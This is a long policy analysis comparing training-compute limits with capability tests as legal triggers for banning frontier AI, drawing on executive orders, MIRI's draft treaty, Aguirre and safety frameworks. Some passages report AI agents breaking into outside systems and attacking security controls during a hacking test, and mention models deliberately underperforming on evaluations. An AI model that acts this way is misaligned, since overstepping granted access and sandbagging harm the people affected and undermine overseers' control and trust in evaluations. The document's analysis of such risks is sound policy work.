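# Compute limits versus capability tests as the legal trigger for banning AI systems

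## What a legal trigger is, and the two main ways to write one

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly single out the most powerful models. Some require developers to report on these models or test them for dangerous abilities. Several proposals go further and would ban AI above some level of danger, or allow only AI that works as a tool, on bounded tasks and under human direction. Every law of this kind needs a trigger, which is a fact that, once established, places a model or its developer under a legal duty or ban. Two kinds of trigger dominate the debate. A compute limit applies when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, reaches a fixed amount. A capability trigger applies when tests or expert judgement establish that a model has reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

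### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, contained both kinds of trigger. It required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition of that term depended mainly on what a model can do. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that were trained on broad data, were usable in many contexts, and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples of these tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things,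 even if it had safeguards against misuse.

A company planning its next model could not simply look up whether the model would fit that description. The order left it to the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions. Until Commerce did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

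The description and the number did not cover the same models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that applying the description requires a subjective evaluation of the model, while the stopgap is an objective figure that a laboratory can check. For general-purpose models, only the figure mattered. A developer had to report a harmless model trained with twice 10^26 operations, but not a model trained with half of 10^26, however good it was at designing toxins. This mismatch was theoretical when the order appeared, because the drafters had set the figure just above the state of the art, and the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

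President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order's figure of 10^26 still appears in later bills.

### Training compute and capability tests

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Developers can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and they do so anyway because they have to budget for it. (Laws differ on which operations to count, for example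 whether to include later fine-tuning.) Lawmakers are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it tend to predict unfamiliar text more accurately and can generally do more, though their abilities improve much less smoothly than their predictions.

A capability test examines the trained model itself, so it can't be run until there is a model to test. In benchmarking, testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. One common benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and search for flaws or harmful behaviour using whatever methods seem promising. This reveals more about a model but makes it harder to compare with others. To test for the dangers that worry lawmakers, testers go beyond exam questions and check, for example, whether a model can find a new security hole in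 real software or carry out a long task without guidance.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers' older distinction between rules and standards bears on the choice. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature sets its content in advance, and a driver can check compliance on the speedometer. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what care the conditions required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the trade-off in economic terms. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more once in force because people must predict how a court will interpret them and courts must then interpret them. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to something they plan to do, their conduct is more likely to follow the law's content.

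For frontier AI, there are reasons both for and against a detailed rule. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so the work of writing one would serve few cases. But each case involves a lot of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing its 2023 model GPT-4 at well over 100 million dollars, and a company about to spend that much has good reason to want to know beforehand whether the result will be legal.

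Compute limits and capability triggers can each be written as rules or as standards, although the 2023 order fits the pattern of compute limits as rules and capability triggers as standards. A law that covered models trained with "exceptionally large" amounts of compute would be a standard, and a law that covered any model scoring above 80% on a named test would be a rule. *Executive Order 14409*, signed by President Trump on June 2, 2026, falls somewhere between a rule and a standard. It contains no compute figure but has agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold may well be exact, but a developer cannot look it up in the law and has to ask the government where a model stands.

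### What tool-only proposals would forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has written one of the more complete plans for keeping AI a tool. An early version of his essay, *Close the Gates* (2023), opposed training neural networks that outperform nearly everyone across a wide range of intellectual work. Although this is an objection to a capability, the essay's remedy was a hard limit on computation.

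The current version, *Keep the Future Human*, describes the target more precisely, as a combination of three properties at or above top human level: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Systems that lack at least one of these would be allowed. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre lists several permissible tools, including AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go but can do nothing else, passive "oracles" that answer questions without acting, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. More powerful systems could also be allowed if people stay centrally involved in what they do and guarantees limit any autonomy they have.

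None of the three properties has a natural cut-off. An assistant that books flights has some autonomy, and one that runs a company's purchasing has more. Aguirre accepts that people will not agree on when a system has the forbidden combination. In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he therefore uses the three properties to determine who faces strict liability, which means paying for harm without proof of fault, and to guide a licensing system. He bases the outright ban on compute limits, initially 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a system runs. Reporting would start at 10^25 FLOP. He concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a cap would have to be quite low to stop every dangerous general system.

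A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026 uses a capability test instead. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Like the 2023 order, it would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to gain either capability. The summary gives no numerical threshold.

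### Training, internal use and release

A ban can apply to training a model, using it inside the company that made it, or releasing it to outsiders. A test that works only on a finished model comes too late to prevent banned training, but it can still be run before the model is used or released.

| Act the law forbids | What anyone can know beforehand | Is a test of the finished model in time? |
|---|---|---|
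| Training | Planned compute, data and design; forecasts of ability | No, though tests on a half-trained model could halt a run |
| Internal use | All of that, plus tests of the finished model | Yes for harm through use; no for theft, since the model already exists |
| Release | All of that, plus experience from internal use | Yes for harm by outside users; no for harm inside the company |

Product law mostly applies at the point of release. A medicine in the manufacturer's laboratory endangers few people, so regulators can wait for the trials. The evaluation organisation METR doubts that the same is true of AI. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that arise before release, including theft of a powerful model, misuse by employees, and the model itself pursuing goals nobody intended. The first two require no assumption about the model's own behaviour.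 In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a smart model with aims contrary to its developers' would do harm during training or internal testing, so external release is no longer the barrier that matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that if companies hand their AI research over to such a model, an intervention timed to its public release would probably fail. It also warns that rules which merely delay release widen the gap between what companies have and what the public can see.

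A ban on release leaves some of the danger in place because an unreleased model can still be stolen. Unlike the arguments about a model's own aims, this argument doesn't depend on a forecast about misaligned systems.

Current law is often unclear about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, although "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally is contested, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) devotes a chapter to the question. A law against internal use would also need a way to detect it because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, outsiders can see a release but not internal use.

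Aguirre would have the law stop dangerous systems at the remaining stage, training, because once a company has built something at great cost there will be pressure to use it and temptation to steal it. *Keep the Future Human* calls building first and judging safety afterwards "a dangerous road". Anyone who accepts this needs a trigger that can be applied before the run begins, when planned compute is known but capability can't yet be measured. Defenders of capability triggers can answer with forecasts, or with tests at intervals during training, which some evaluators want, according to Axios. Interim tests would catch a model partway through training, but only after the run had started.

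### Reporting duties and bans

Nearly all the compute thresholds that governments have adopted trigger paperwork and precautions. The 2023 order required reports. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but may still build and sell it. Even the capability trigger in the 2026 order leads only to a voluntary arrangement. Companies can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

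A mistake under such a law does little harm. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer files unnecessary documents; if it fails to cover a dangerous one, the government learns of it late. Under a ban, the first mistake deprives society of a useful system, and the second lets a developer lawfully build what the law was meant to prevent. The penalties are also heavier. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Because their ban covers development as well as deployment, a developer could commit the offence by finishing a model whose abilities nobody could measure beforehand.

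We can therefore learn little from experience with reporting thresholds about how the same figures would work as bans. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve scrutiny, and capability as the main trigger for stronger measures, including a pause. They consider compute too poor a proxy for risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a reason to look closer, but notes that some proposals add an upper tier beyond which nobody may develop a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium.

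This is the most direct objection to a compute-based ban, but it is weaker for training than for release. Koessler and colleagues count the start of a large training run as a high-stakes decision. At that point there is no model to test, so a capability threshold has to rely on a forecast, and planned compute is one of the main inputs to that forecast. Aguirre also wants limits that the United States and China could each verify the other was keeping, and a rival state is unlikely to accept a developer's own test results, or an expert panel's reading of them, as proof.

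### Criteria for comparing triggers

The disagreement over triggers involves several issues, and a trigger that does well on one often does badly on another. This report uses six criteria to separate the issues.

1. Closeness to the danger: how well the measured fact tracks the harm. Even capability falls short here, since risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared.
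2. Certainty: whether a developer, a regulator and a judge, looking at the same facts, would agree on which side of the line a model falls.
3. Cost of checking: the money, expertise and access that verification takes. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, from which an auditor can work out compute; a thorough red-teaming exercise needs specialists and deep access to the model.
4. Timing: whether the fact is available before training, before internal use or only before release.
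5. Resistance to evasion: how hard it is to stay formally below the line while building what the law forbids. A developer might split up a training run or account for it creatively, or might train a model to underperform on a known test.
6. Ease of updating: how quickly the trigger can follow the technology, and who has the power to move it. The 2023 order told Commerce to revise its conditions regularly, whereas a number in a statute stays put until the legislature votes again.

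## The case for a fixed limit on training compute

Some supporters of compute limits want an easy way to pick out the models that regulators should examine, while others want to stop anyone from training the largest models. Both groups rely on the same properties of training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest account of those properties, but they support using the limits only to select models for examination.

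### What makes compute usable in law

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight. The paper first links compute to ability through scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Greater ability tends to bring greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to an attacker and more people will come to depend on it. Both links are loose. The paper calls compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and bases much of its case on compute's other properties.

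One argument for a fixed limit is that compute is easy to measure. An Nvidia A100, a chip once standard for AI training, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the total for a training run. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. The total is a single number that keeps its meaning over time, whereas benchmarks go out of date. Developers also know it roughly in advance, so a law can require precautions during training, such as better security against theft.

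Outsiders can check the figure from a cloud company's records without seeing the model's design or data, so the developer keeps its trade secrets.

Compute is also hard to reduce without losing capability. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, so staying under the limit this way also reduces the danger. A model trained to fail a capability test, by contrast, keeps the capability. Heim and Koessler accept that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for a reporting rule that an agency revises periodically. It is less reassuring for a ban, because a dangerous model below the limit is equally dangerous whether its developer was evading the law or had better algorithms.

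Finally, the more compute a training run uses, the more it costs. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about 7 million dollars, and for 10^26 about 70 million. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and small companies, though this becomes less true each year as computation gets cheaper.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics on these and other properties. Their ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements. Three of the metrics compare as follows.

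| Property | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Available before training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ease of outside verification | High | Medium | Medium |

People who want to base a ban on training compute think timing matters more than correlation with risk. Compute ranks last on that correlation, which would seem to be the most important criterion for a ban.

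### The argument for stopping before training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, and its staff have drafted a treaty to prevent that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the resulting system's capabilities, but limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. In a separate post on the treaty's thresholds, MIRI argues that by the time tests reveal a dangerous system, it may be impossible to contain.

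The draft also gives a practical reason for a fixed limit. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive measures. A model that could do AI research would be especially troublesome, because it might find more efficient training methods and so undo the effect of restricting hardware.

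People who do not favour a halt can also accept the point about timing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes regulation and international oversight of large training runs, and calls it untenable to discover a system's capabilities only after training, when it could do serious harm or thieves could steal it. Capability tests are also immature. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), there are still no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

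The rest of the argument is about the consequences of mistakes. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. A small calculation shows what the analogy assumes.

Let p be the probability, judged beforehand, that a particular training run would produce a catastrophic system. Let C be the cost of the catastrophe, and B the benefit of the model if it turns out harmless. Permitting the run has an expected cost of pC. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, the benefit that society gives up if the model would have been harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

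pC > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (B + C).

If the harm from the catastrophe would be a thousand times the model's value, a regulator should block any training run with more than about a 0.1% chance of causing it. If the ratio is a million, the break-even chance is about one in a million. The regulator only needs to know that the chance exceeds this very small threshold, so ignorance about the model's capabilities counts in favour of a ban here.

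Whether blocking is right depends mostly on the ratio of C to B. Scher and colleagues have extinction in mind, and they report that many experts put the chance of future AI causing it at around 10%. If p is 10%, blocking is right whenever C is more than nine times B. But that estimate covers the whole future of AI, and the chance that a single run just over the limit would cause extinction must be far smaller. B also grows with the scope of the ban. The treaty's drafters envisage a halt that could last decades, so the loss would include a great deal of scientific progress and economic growth.

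The calculation also assumes that permission cannot be withdrawn. If tests during training would catch a dangerous system in time with probability d, the expected harm from permitting the run falls to (1 − d)pC. If C is a thousand times B and d is 90%, the break-even chance rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Supporters of a ban must think that d is low, either because the tests miss dangers or because the harm comes before anyone acts on the results.

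Blocking a run is also worth pC only if it prevents the catastrophe. If another country carries out the same run a year later, the ban has only delayed it by a year. Supporters answer that the necessary chips come from very few suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each internationally controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

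p also has to rise with compute. If a run at half the limit were as likely to end in catastrophe as a run at twice the limit, the same reasoning would forbid both, and there would be no reason to set the limit where it is.

### Where the proposals set their limits

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. Later plans differ widely on the amount.

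In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP, which was more than any existing model had used when he wrote. He expected to adjust the cap as people learned how capability grows with compute. The cap is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He wants that prohibition to be defined as precisely as possible, but thinks regulators can use judgement on powerful systems that fall short of superintelligence. He also proposes a limit on running speed, equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

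The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* include data preparation and fine-tuning in a model's total compute. If the model learned from the outputs of a larger one, the total also includes the compute used to train the larger model, so a developer could not get under the cap by releasing only the smaller one.

Below the cap, a developer's legal duties would depend on the system's capabilities. A system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would need government approval of its safety plan before training and a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A system strong in two of the three would also need a safety case before deployment, but only registration before training. Above the cap, the law would forbid training and deployment until an international agreement lifted the limit. An international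 agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

MIRI's draft treaty sets its ban a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and could use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Governments can't recall a model once it has been available to download, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications to it. The ban would have ruled out much of the training companies were already doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which keeps the same thresholds, puts about 30 above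 10^25.

MIRI defends the low limit mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws predict loss, which is hard to translate into real-world ability, and they assume fixed algorithms and data. Frontier models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, by which time a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It admits that the limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence.

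The drafters chose the lower figure for practical reasons. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24, so hobbyists would not break the rules by accident and a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use to someone trying to cheat. The drafters cite arms control as a precedent for the general approach. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and they argue that numerical limits like this prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing practice.

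The draft's capability clause prohibits superintelligence developed "by any means" and defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely run a full test for that ability, so the draft uses compute as a proxy and presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. The treaty's technical body could also pause runs in the monitored band that showed worrying abilities. It could approve larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

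*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, gives capability a larger role. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, to build stable international oversight, and then to develop a proper science of measuring intelligence. In a policy brief for governments, ControlAI proposes national regulators who would enforce safety rules on companies whose models exceed certain compute thresholds and general-intelligence benchmarks. The regulators would license frontier developers and ban particular abilities outright, such as unauthorised self-copying. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* and describes it as more centralised than his own plan, because all frontier development would go through a single international body. The plan leaves the science of measurement until last, so its regulators would presumably have to rely for years on benchmarks that still need much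 improvement.

Aguirre and MIRI want to prevent the same thing for much the same reasons, but Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run at MIRI's cap would cost about $700,000, and one at Aguirre's would cost about $700 million. The precautionary argument supports having a limit but doesn't determine where to set it. That depends on guesses about how fast p rises with compute and on what other protection the law provides. Aguirre can accept a high cap partly because licensing and liability would cover the systems below it.

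### From a filter to a ban

Heim and Koessler would not go this far. They think a legal duty should be only as strict as the quality of its metric justifies. A crude proxy should trigger light, provisional duties such as notification and testing, and the test results should then determine what else the developer must do. They add that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, other things being equal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, attaches the strictest requirement to a threshold below the frontier.

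*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, takes the same view. So does *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer that calls it foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may deploy a model. But the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts and found them divided on what role compute thresholds should play.

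Transformer's objection concerns deployment and is weaker before training, when a regulator has nothing to test. Heim and Koessler themselves observe that irreversible, large-scale harm calls for metrics that are available in advance. They allow compute to trigger precautions, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They also relax their general objection where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies.

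To justify a ban, a defender must first show what is at stake. This requires a claim about superintelligence that no property of compute supports. Someone who thinks p is negligible at every feasible scale can accept every property Heim and Koessler list and still reject the ban.

Defenders of a fixed limit must also explain why regulators shouldn't decide case by case. Belfield suggests that today's duty to notify governments of large runs could develop into risk assessments and eventually into pre-approval, which is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A developer that couldn't show its run to be acceptably safe would be refused permission. The amount of compute would determine only whether a developer had to apply. MIRI's position implies that no developer could show today that a very large run is acceptably safe, because nobody can predict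 what the system will be able to do. If MIRI is right, an honest regulator would refuse every application above some scale, and pre-approval would amount to a ban, except that a developer with a better argument could still get permission.

A harder problem is how the ban would end. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can use tests of the model to try to show that it poses no systemic risk. A ban on training would leave no such model to test. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this by having the treaty's technical body evaluate smaller models and adjust the thresholds accordingly. But that requires extrapolating from small models to large ones, which MIRI thinks nobody can do reliably while algorithms and data keep improving. MIRI suggests that solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped that improvement too. A ban that also covered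 research could therefore produce some of the evidence needed to relax it, which a ban on large runs alone probably could not.

Another reason for the draft's restrictions on research is that the compute needed for a given ability falls every year, so a fixed limit would gradually stop keeping dangerous systems out. Controls on research would slow that fall, but they would make the ban considerably more burdensome by extending it from data centres to ideas. They also might not be enough. One reader of MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would suffice for a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 27 hours, and no government could realistically police such small amounts of computation.

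Using a compute limit as more than a filter is therefore easier to justify when the limit is high. If a single run could do irreversible harm and tests would come too late, there is good reason to forbid runs far larger than any yet attempted, at least until forecasts improve. Aguirre's cap was above the frontier when he proposed it, and it fits fairly well with the exception that Heim and Koessler make for high thresholds. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP requires a stronger premise, either that better methods will soon make runs of that size dangerous or that the uncertainty is wide enough to justify stopping at a scale that dozens of models had already passed without catastrophe. Each harmless model above that limit is some evidence that the next one trained by similar methods will also be harmless, but it is much weaker evidence about what new methods could do with the same compute.

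## The case for a trigger based on what a model can do

People who prefer a capability trigger think the law should forbid the danger itself, or the closest thing to it that anyone can test. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the harm that may follow. Both proxies are imprecise, so a compute limit can catch a large model with no dangerous abilities and miss a small model that has them. Many supporters of compute limits accept this but doubt that anyone can measure capability in time.

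### Criticism of compute limits since 2024

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticized the compute proxy in detail. Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She credited better data, additional training on instructions, and techniques that let a finished model spend more computation on each answer. This last group of techniques adds nothing to training compute, so a limit on training compute misses their effect.

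Her comparisons are weak evidence because they use parameter counts rather than compute. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much compute to train as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as much text. The models she compared are also obsolete now, but the ways of gaining ability with little extra training compute are still relevant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists extra computation during use, fine-tuning, and distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) as gaps in compute limits.

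Hooker also argued that scale is a poor guide to particular abilities. Coding skill has improved fairly steadily across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. A legislature that sets its limit at 10^25 or 10^26 operations is therefore guessing where danger begins, and Hooker found that no government had justified its figure.

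She would have regulators examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines several measures, including benchmarks for the risks that worry the government, so her proposal is not a pure capability trigger. Examining the top-ranked models makes sense for audits, but banning them does not. Some models always rank at the top, so a ban would apply even in a year when every model was harmless. It would also permit a dangerous model if enough others were more dangerous.

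In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than 100 million dollars. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation or on a system's "actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

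Only part of Newsom's message supports a capability trigger. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, all of which concern how a system is used. A law based on these factors alone could exempt a model capable of designing a pathogen if its owner used it only to draft emails.

Transformer defends compute limits by arguing that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Hooker's examples don't refute this, because a model can overtake an older or weaker large model without reaching the frontier. But a ban also has to stop developers who later reach the same ability with less compute.

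Those later developers are central to the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball observed that compute is a cost, so AI developers want to use less of it even without a legal reason to. Banks, by contrast, want to grow even though American law regulates large banks more strictly. If the legislature keeps raising its limit to follow the largest models, smaller companies will soon match today's capabilities while staying under it. If it leaves the limit alone, the law will cover more of the industry every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) later projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and a ban at that level would make all of them illegal to build.

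After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, Ball added in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that SB 1047 would probably not have covered it. The bill was becoming outdated before it could take effect. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the problem extends beyond this bill. Regulators could use compute to track and roughly predict progress because scale was the main driver of ability, but reasoning methods weaken that assumption.

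Ball does not advocate capability triggers either. He doubts that even a developer would necessarily know a model's "potential capabilities" before training it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models.

### Why a count of operations cannot define a tool

Lawmakers who want to allow only tools have another reason not to rely on training compute: it doesn't determine whether a system is a tool. That depends on how far the system acts alone, how many kinds of task it can take on and how it behaves when it meets an obstacle. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would still be a tool even if it had taken 10^27 FLOP to train. The same trained model, with the same training compute, can also be a tool in one product and an agent in another, depending on what software and accounts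 it can reach and whether a person approves each step.

Developers already treat autonomy as something they can test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, includes a category called long-range autonomy. It covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions on its own, enough for a serious cyberattack.

A model's behaviour is separate from its ability. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into outside systems, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, while Astra, a newer model that is much better at hacking, never did. OpenAI had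 trained Astra to respect security restrictions and modelled the test on a known incident, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

Astra is less like a tool than Sol in what it can do, but it behaved more like one in this test. Legislators writing a tool-only law have to decide whether to define a tool by ability or by behavior. A cautious legislature would choose ability, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does, because a developer can train good conduct into a model and someone else may be able to train it out again.

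This argument shows that compute can't define a tool. A compute limit could still help keep AI a tool if nobody could build a highly capable autonomous system without a very large training run.

### How to build a capability trigger

Several companies have set capability triggers for themselves in safety frameworks that specify the precautions each ability calls for. OpenAI's is a good example because a model reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity in August and September 2026. The framework was over a year old by then, but in May OpenAI (2026) had described it as still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks.

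The work starts with a threat scenario, a specific account of how AI could lead to serious harm. OpenAI's framework focuses on harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. In one scenario, a lone attacker hacks military or industrial systems.

The developer then looks for an ability that the attacker lacks and a model might supply. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls such gaps bottlenecks. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the bottleneck might be laboratory skill. For the hacker, it is a supply of zero-day exploits, which are attacks through flaws the software's makers don't yet know about.

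Next, the developer has to decide how much of the ability is too much. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can use tools to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

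Words such as "many" and "hardened" are open to dispute. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a similar problem with the lower, "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, which doesn't specify whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. A company can tolerate vague terms because it interprets its own policy, but a developer facing prison would want "many systems" replaced with a specific number.

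Testers then turn the stated level into tasks. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While attempting these tasks, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a web page. These last tests resemble the threat scenario far more closely than the benchmarks do, but they require experts and time.

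The scores mean little unless testers bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI reported Astra's benchmark results using the access it gives approved defenders, because the ordinary product restricts some abilities. The Frontier Model Forum advises checking whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. If a model is underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation or a cautious estimate of what the model could do.

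Even good tests can miss an ability, so the trigger needs a safety margin. On August 7, after a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it did not announce until September 1 that the model had reached that level. In a statute, this margin would become a burden of proof. Requiring the developer to rule out the ability will lead to bans on some harmless models, while requiring the regulator to prove it will delay bans on some dangerous ones.

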